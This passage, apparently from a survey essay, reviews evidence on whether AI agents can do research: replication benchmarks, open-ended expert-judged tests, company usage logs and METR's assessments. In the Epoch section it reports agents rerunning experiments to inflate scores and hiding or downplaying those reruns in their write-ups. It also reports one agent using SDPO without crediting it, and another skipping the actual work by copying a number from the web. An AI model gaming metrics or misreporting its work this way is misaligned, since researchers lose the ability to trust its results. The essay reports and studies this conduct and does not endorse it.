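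In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then read the agents' logs and found more problems. In total, 15 tasks had errors, which mostly make agents look worse than they are, and 20 had shortcuts that make them look better, such as a file that already contained the answer. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Agents also succeeded outside the original fields, scoring between 84% and 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

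The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 51% with the scaffold that Opus 4.6 had used to get 100%, but 95% with OpenAI's own coding agent. A low score may therefore reflect a poor match between the model and its scaffold.

CORE-Bench is easier than much real reproduction work. The developers chose only papers whose code they could run successfully in less than 45 minutes, and they ask for a few results from each. In some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Someone whose result differs from the paper's has to decide whether the paper is wrong or they made a mistake.

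Agents may be poor at this sort of judgement. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers, their average confidence was 32%, but 93% of the answers were correct. The agents were also no better than chance at telling their correct answers from incorrect ones. This does no harm in a benchmark, because the testers have the answers, but it could be a problem for a researcher working on a new question, who has no answers to check against.

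### The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the early history of the NanoGPT speedrun. In each one, the agent starts with the program that set one human record and tries to match the next. It may get a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the changes to the code), a description in ordinary language, or a short imitation of a research paper. Agents can also get several hints at once or none. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

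Fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

For example, if the old record is 10 minutes, the next record is 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup. If its program is slower than the old record, the score is negative.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, which usually did best, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints. Even when told the idea, these models had serious difficulty turning it into working code. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it introduced bugs when it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint, whereas without a hint it often left the program unchanged.

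A further test measured whether o3-mini could build on its own work. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup. For the second, it recovered about 60% when it started from the human program, but only about 20% when it started from its own. Continuing from its own work, it recovered none of the third. A benchmark of separate tasks can miss this problem because each task starts from something that works.

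These scores and the PaperBench scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test can show progress only if researchers repeat it on later models. On MLE-bench, for example, the best agent's score rose from 17% when the benchmark came out to 64% by February 2026.

### Answers that models may already know

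Published papers and their code often end up in the training data of later models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that this problem is greatest for benchmarks based on reproducing or rediscovering published work. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test.

The effect of this leakage depends on the benchmark. PaperBench gives the agent the paper, so remembering the paper helps little, but remembering the original code, which is online for almost all of the 20 papers, could help more. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to have affected most models in early 2025, but expected that it could inflate later scores. In the speedrunning benchmark, a model that remembers the next record effectively has a hint. Zhao and colleagues note that the agents they examined failed to match the human speedups, even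 if those speedups were in their training data.

In CORE-Bench, an agent can avoid running the code if it finds the answer elsewhere. In one run that Nadgir and colleagues describe, broken links made the data folder look empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, an automatic check of the answer would have accepted it.

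Testers can forbid certain websites and search an agent's logs for them afterwards. PaperBench's testers did this and gave zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used forbidden sources. They cannot check a model's memory in the same way. *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends building tests from material that appeared after a model's training data ends. But each new model would then need new papers, and a single rubric takes weeks of work with the paper's author.

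### How much of research is replication?

Someone replicating a paper starts with its question and its method, and also knows that the method worked. If a replication gives the wrong result, the most likely cause is a mistake in the new code, so it makes sense to keep debugging. The original researchers could not be sure whether they had a bug or a bad idea, and had to decide when to give up. Weaker models handled this decision badly in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment.

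Some benchmarks provide less of this help. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 tasks based on claims from the social and behavioral sciences, and does not supply the new data needed to test them. In REPRO-Bench, agents rate how well the main findings of social science papers reproduce, including some that do not. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes performance on REPRO-Bench as still low. These tasks require more judgement about evidence, but the agents still do not choose the question.

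Rubrics like PaperBench's would not work for original conceptual research. If testers wrote a rubric for a famous philosophical argument and asked agents to reconstruct it from the conclusion, an agent that produced a different and better argument would get a low score. This is not a problem for replication, where the aim is to match the original.

A defender of replication tests can reply that researchers spend much of their time on the same kind of work, such as setting up software, implementing other people's methods and fixing bugs. An agent that can do this work is useful even if it never produces an original idea. Nadgir and colleagues provide some evidence from a small randomized experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. The true difference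 may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. However, the participants were members of the research team and knew when they had an agent's help, and there were no independently verified answers to check the results against.

The time saved on a whole project depends on how much of it is implementation and debugging. If that part takes six days of a ten-day project, doing it twice as fast reduces the total to seven days. Even if agents did it instantly, four days would remain for choosing the question, designing the study and interpreting the results. High replication scores are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up empirical research, but much weaker evidence that it can do it alone. Conceptual research involves far less implementation and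 debugging, so the same agents would speed it up less, even if they were equally good at the thinking that both kinds require.

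## Open-ended research judged by experts

In the tests described so far, people supply the question and usually the measure of success or the method as well. A smaller group of studies leaves more of these decisions to the agent. In some, the agent has to invent something, and researchers compare the result with human work that the agent has not seen. In others, the agent has to produce a whole piece of research, which experts read and grade. Nearly all of this research is empirical, but it requires judgement that benchmarks tend not to test.

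### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The agent has to develop a new method of post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

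The score is the fraction of a human improvement that the agent recovers, as in the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark. Here the improvement is SDPO's gain over a strong older method. Sol scored 15%. Fable 5 scored 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Sol would score 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the score fell when Epoch compared methods after similar amounts of training time. Sol's small gain also seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

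Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which let random variation produce a higher score. Their logs show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups explained the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduces the benefit of using an agent.

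While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models did better, but their scores are weak evidence that they can invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, then gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

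Having the idea was therefore not enough. Fable 5.1 is an especially informative case because it abandoned a method that works. An agent that gives up too early on a known method will probably also give up too early on a new one, where it has less reason to persist.

The test is an imperfect comparison with people. It covers only one invention, which Epoch chose because it had succeeded. Most human attempts to devise a better training method presumably fail too, and nobody gave a group of researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours to see how many would come close to SDPO. Fable 5's score may also understate its ability, since Anthropic deliberately limited what the model can do in frontier AI research. But these limits did not stop it from leading Prime Intellect's speedrun.

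An earlier test gave a more favorable result. METR asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview to work on a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. According to an online summary titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the model's insights. But METR found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Counting insights gives credit for partial success, whereas Epoch's score depends on how well the finished method works.

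Both tests need human work that the models have not seen, and such work is scarce. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses published work instead. It takes five papers that leading conferences selected as highlights, keeps the data, scoring code and older methods, and withholds each paper's proposed method. This produces 39 smaller tasks and needs no cooperation from the original researchers. However, later models may have memorized the papers, as probably happened with the newer models in Epoch's test.

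### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a research question, whereas Epoch's agents had a number to improve. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the same conference without seeing the original. One of the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

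The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers do not know who wrote them. AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviews are noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

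One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt, including how well people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when new data differs from the data a certain kind of model was given, which can make its predictions unreliable. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 on both questions. For each, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, GPU time for experiments, full web access and feedback from several AI reviewers on request.

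Both papers got clear rejections:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. They objected mostly to what the agents did next. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made some decisions after seeing the results. The five main traits it studied seemed hand-picked. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after the few it tried had failed.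 Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents' logs show how they ended up with such weak papers. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small experiments. It had more than four days left, but instead of starting again, it argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and not allowing the agent to report that it had no answer.

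AI reviewers warned the agents about serious problems. One review pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work, which was close to Nguyen's main objection. But the reviews also raised many minor problems, and the agents gave them similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. AI could be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. The experiment can't establish this because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

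The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and compiled complete papers. People had to repair only one bug, which was in the scaffold. Of the 11 collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. For example, training a model on narrow examples of harmful behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the personas agent found that training it only on the style of such examples did not.

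To check whether the model or the scaffold caused the failures, the team repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent. Sol used real data where Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial changes, which was a significant improvement, but it otherwise failed in similar ways. It also managed its budget badly. Opus 4.8 had left more than half of its $3,000 unspent on both questions, while Sol spent everything in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

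Sol was more honest here than in Epoch's test. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, and the team found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented experiments either. Sol may have behaved differently because Epoch's task gave it a metric to inflate and this one did not, though with so few runs this is only a guess. If it is right, metrics make research easier to check but also give agents a reason to mislead the people checking it.

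The study includes only five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots that the reviewers never graded. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsher than a typical reviewer or preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They disclose this, and they surveyed collaborators with different expectations before sharing any results. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

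The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and both papers broke the conference's page limit, so bias probably does not explain the rejections, though it could have affected how the team interpreted them. The comparison with people is also incomplete. The original researchers spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power, and nobody asked other experts to answer the same questions in six days. The team has good reason to doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents did not use all the resources they had, but this does not show what a person would have achieved by the same deadline.

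### METR's tests of judgement

METR has also used open-ended tasks to evaluate new models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. People who build a benchmark make these decisions in advance. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time and tests.

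METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. This brings METR's testing closer to a researcher's work, but the task had only a supporting role. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Benchmarks are much cheaper to run than open-ended studies, so even an evaluator that wants to measure judgement has far more evidence about work that can be checked.

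The same imbalance affects METR's conclusions about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) called it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on what Anthropic had said. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was less certain about this. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before publication, although METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final versions.

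In another of METR's tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This requires considerable judgement, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find a task that requires it and anticipate how a model could get a high score without having that ability. No program can check whether a design succeeds, and trying it on a few models would give only partial evidence.

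Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to other reports, METR called some of them "borderline-useful". Both accounts can be true if the best designs came close to METR's standard without meeting it. In that case, the headline result leaves out a difference that matters for forecasting, because a model that nearly meets the standard may need much less improvement than one whose designs are worthless.

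"Useful to METR" is also a high standard. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they could reject a competent proposal because they already have something better. They also know which evaluations METR needs, and the result depends partly on how much of this information the models had. It would be easier to interpret if compared with the share of human proposals that meet the same standard. Still, these researchers judge evaluation designs as part of their normal work, so their scores measure usefulness more directly than a benchmark would.

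### Scoring the same work twice

When a model does well on a benchmark and badly on an open-ended task, the gap could come from the task or from the scoring. Scoring the same work both automatically and by hand is one way to separate the two.

In 2025, METR compared automatic tests with expert review on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' own automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers then read the code and judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood. The code often did the main job correctly but lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or had other quality problems. Both scores are for the same work, so the drop from 38% to zero comes entirely from the change in scoring.

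A larger METR study from March 2026 used code from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Four people who maintain projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. For example, if they approved 34% of the AI's changes, the adjusted approval rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

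These studies are about software, not research, and they may exaggerate the problem. The agents had no chance to fix their code in response to maintainers' comments, as human contributors normally would. Missing documentation is also easy to add. The faults in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested were harder to repair, because replacing a badly chosen dataset means rerunning the experiments.

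Automatic tests and expert reviews also measure different things. Tests check whether code does certain things correctly, while a maintainer also considers whether including it would improve the project. Similarly, a program can confirm that an experiment ran and that its numbers are accurate, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the experiment was worth running. If experts would accept only half of the work that passes an automatic test, a benchmark based on that test overstates how much usable work an agent produces. It could still rank models correctly if that share is similar for all of them.

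### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Expert judgement can also make AI look better than it is. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these alongside proposals from an AI system, without knowing which were which. The raters judged the AI's ideas more novel, averaging 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

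In a 2025 follow-up, the same team had 43 researchers carry out both AI and human ideas. Each researcher received an idea at random, typically spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

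The first study was careful by the usual standards, with blind review and a large group of experts. Its ratings accurately captured the experts' impressions of the proposals but poorly predicted how the ideas would turn out. A proposal can sound original because it combines things nobody has combined before, and only carrying it out shows that the combination doesn't help. Reviewers of executed projects can also see problems with the choice of datasets and comparisons, which a short proposal leaves vague.

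This is a serious warning for tests of conceptual research. Experts who rate a philosophical argument or a proposed approach to alignment are in the same position as the reviewers in the first study, but usually nobody can run an equivalent of the second. Other people may find weaknesses later as they criticize the argument or build on it, but that takes too long for a benchmark and produces no clear final score. Ratings of AI's conceptual work could therefore be too high for the same reason that the first ratings of its research ideas were.

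When testing takes few resources, developers can let an AI test its own ideas. Si and colleagues did this in a January 2026 study, using an automated system that turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments and returned the results. On one training problem, ten rounds of this search produced a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method. The team also tried training a model directly on the results. This improved the model's average idea but not its best ones, because the model learned to keep proposing simple changes that were likely to work.

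These models are now old, so their specific scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the contrast between the studies is more likely to remain relevant. An AI whose proposals were worse than they looked could still find a strong method once it had experimental feedback. Its advantage came partly from being able to make mistakes without losing much, as in RE-Bench.

### How much of the edge remains within empirical research

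The same models can look very capable or very weak, depending on the kind of empirical research. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the best human result in Prime Intellect's speedrun, but achieved only 2% of SDPO's gain in Epoch's test. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speedup comparable to one or two human records in METR's speedrun, but both of its papers for Kirgis and colleagues were far below the conference's standard. All of these tasks are empirical machine learning research, so much of AI's apparent strength at empirical research doesn't extend to other empirical tasks, quite apart from any comparison with conceptual research.

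These comparisons are uncontrolled. In the speedrun, any reliable time saving counts as progress, whereas a conference paper has to be original, well supported and interesting to other researchers. The same small advance would therefore earn credit in the speedrun but be rejected as a paper. The open-ended tasks also require better writing.

The lack of an automatic score is at most part of the explanation. Epoch's agents had a number to improve, just like those in the speedruns, but speedrun contestants can make progress through many small adjustments, while matching SDPO took a substantial new method. So these tests differ in at least two ways, in whether a number shows that the work is improving and in how big a step the agent has to take. A comparison between a speedrun and an essay on decision theory changes both, and readers may attribute the whole difference in results to the essay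 being conceptual.

Newer models have improved, but probably not enough to remove the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That standard may not be typical of research in general, but the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in the judgement of people who would have to use its work.

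Whether the same weaknesses would affect conceptual research depends on their cause, which the researchers behind the unpublished-papers study disagree about. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor judgement or a tendency to settle on early conclusions. All of these would do at least as much damage in philosophy, where no failed experiment forces a researcher to reconsider. But the agents also misjudged how long tasks would take and forgot instructions over several days. A short philosophical argument requires much less project management, so an agent that cannot run a six-day study might still write a good argument.

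## Evidence from researchers at work with AI

AI companies keep records of what their own researchers ask agents to do. These records cover far more work than any benchmark, and the tasks come from real research rather than from a tester. They are good evidence about which parts of research people now hand over to AI, but weaker evidence about AI's ability, because researchers choose what to hand over and companies choose what to publish.

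### What researchers use agents for

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a rapid rise in its researchers' use of agents. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, although OpenAI notes its computing power had grown too.

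OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

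High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. This is limited evidence that people still do the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A project's plan might fill one page and its code a hundred, so planning would be a tiny share even if agents did all of it. OpenAI also states more directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

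Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The index weights each task by how long it takes people, so short but important decisions count for little. If people need one hour to choose a project and 99 hours to carry it out, an AI that did everything except choose the project would lead 99% of the work.

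### How often delegated tasks succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long each was estimated to take a person and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI summarizes newer results from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without anyone intervening rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Human help makes a large difference on long tasks. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

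These success rates look low beside METR's 50% time horizons, such as the 12 hours it estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of tasks that take two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, and OpenAI's estimates of task length, unlike METR's, may assume a person who already knows the project. A researcher's request is also likely to be vaguer than a benchmark task, and no one has checked in advance that it can be done.

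Success rates also vary widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. People can test the results of both kinds of technical work, so this gap has nothing to do with conceptual research.

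Such differences make it hard to interpret the trend, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that agents always succeed at 70% of debugging tasks and 20% of design tasks:

| | Success rate | Tasks in March | Tasks in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 70% | 10 | 50 |
| Design | 20% | 90 | 50 |
| Overall success | | 25% | 45% |

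The overall rate almost doubles because researchers have learned what to delegate, although the agents have not improved at either kind of task. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time, and this bias would arise if the tasks got harder within each group. Some of the rise probably reflects real improvement, since results on fixed benchmarks got much better over the same period, but the logs alone can't show how much.

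A success rate for delegated tasks also leaves out the tasks that researchers did themselves. If a researcher has 100 tasks, delegates 60 and gets 28 back finished, the success rate is 47%, but agents have completed only 28% of the tasks. The researcher may have expected an agent to fail at the 40 tasks they kept, or never thought of delegating them. If those 40 include every decision about which question to study, the logs contain no evidence about how well an agent would have made those decisions.

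### Ideas and judgement

OpenAI's interviews provide some information missing from the logs. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. This is consistent with the open-ended tests, in which agents ran experiments competently but chose them badly.

The researchers credited people with all the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

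This is some of the most direct evidence that AI now contributes ideas to important research, and it suggests that the division between human ideas and AI execution may not last. But it is hard to tell how large the contribution was. "Helped generate" could describe an agent that proposed the central idea, or one that produced a chart that led a person to it. Researchers may also remember their own part better than the agent's, or credit an agent with an idea they had to pick out from many bad ones. And a company can test an idea about pretraining by training a model, so the agents and the people working with them had experimental feedback that a philosopher lacks.

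OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best ones. The choice was hypothetical, and an agent with no research judgement could be worth that much if it saved people enough time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check a company's account if they have access to its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*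 (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

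METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and METR thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

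Lorica also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. The index uses benchmarks to measure the finished models, so a doubling means that Anthropic's staff and their agents have become much faster at raising scores on checkable tasks. That is an important result about empirical research, but the models could have improved at this rate without getting any better at judging an argument, and the agents could have produced the improvement without doing any conceptual work.

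Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to share its main conclusions. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mostly to AI, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

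In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR's unpublished case is stronger than its public one. He also notes that someone who saw only the scores of public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at its old rate of progress. The scores of its unreleased models make that hard to believe. Outsiders can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data if a company publishes only part of it.

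A company can also interpret its own data too favorably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers work

Cotra argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two to four.

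Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, and she takes the assessment as a reason to expect faster progress than most outside forecasters do.

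The agreement between the two figures doesn't strongly confirm either one, because Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If labor mattered twice as much as computing power, improving methods three times as fast would take only about five times as much labor. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying employees who understand exactly which kind of speed-up the question means. It also suggests correcting for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy.

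Counts of code have a similar problem. A discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa uses the example of a researcher who spends half their time coding and has to do a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test, for each piece of code. Even if coding became instant, this researcher could produce at most twice as much useful code. If the amount of code more than doubles, either some of it is wasted or extra code can partly replace the other work. One participant said that AI let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

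Randomized trials avoid relying on people's impressions, but they have become difficult to run. A METR trial using data from early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR started a larger trial that August, then decided its results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

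One solution is to give everybody AI and randomize which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning (further training of a model) script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up.

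Because everyone did the same task, this design also removes the problem of people choosing what to delegate. But it measures only the benefit of replacing one model with another, so the total benefit of AI could be much larger. The study is also a pilot with a single task, and METR had already chosen the goal and the metric. The result is good evidence that a better model makes people faster at optimizing code, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would also help them decide which code was worth optimizing.

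### A record of conceptual research

Hardly any of the work in these studies is conceptual. The closest task is choosing research priorities, which people have to do by argument before any results exist. Even then, a company usually finds out within months whether the project it chose worked, but not whether a different one would have been better.

OpenAI's method for measuring success would also exclude most conceptual work, because its classifier counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish. It could count a request to fix a training run, since the run either works afterwards or doesn't. But if a researcher asks an agent whether an argument for an AI system's safety has a hidden flaw, and the agent finds none, there may be no outcome to establish.

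A comparable record for conceptual researchers would need to cover all their tasks, including the ones they did not delegate and why. It would include what the AI contributed to each task, since finding a relevant paper is very different from proposing the central argument or finding a fatal objection. It would also include the time researchers spent reading and rejecting bad suggestions. A philosopher might read forty objections from an AI to find one that matters, and a count of useful objections would leave out the time spent on the other thirty-nine.

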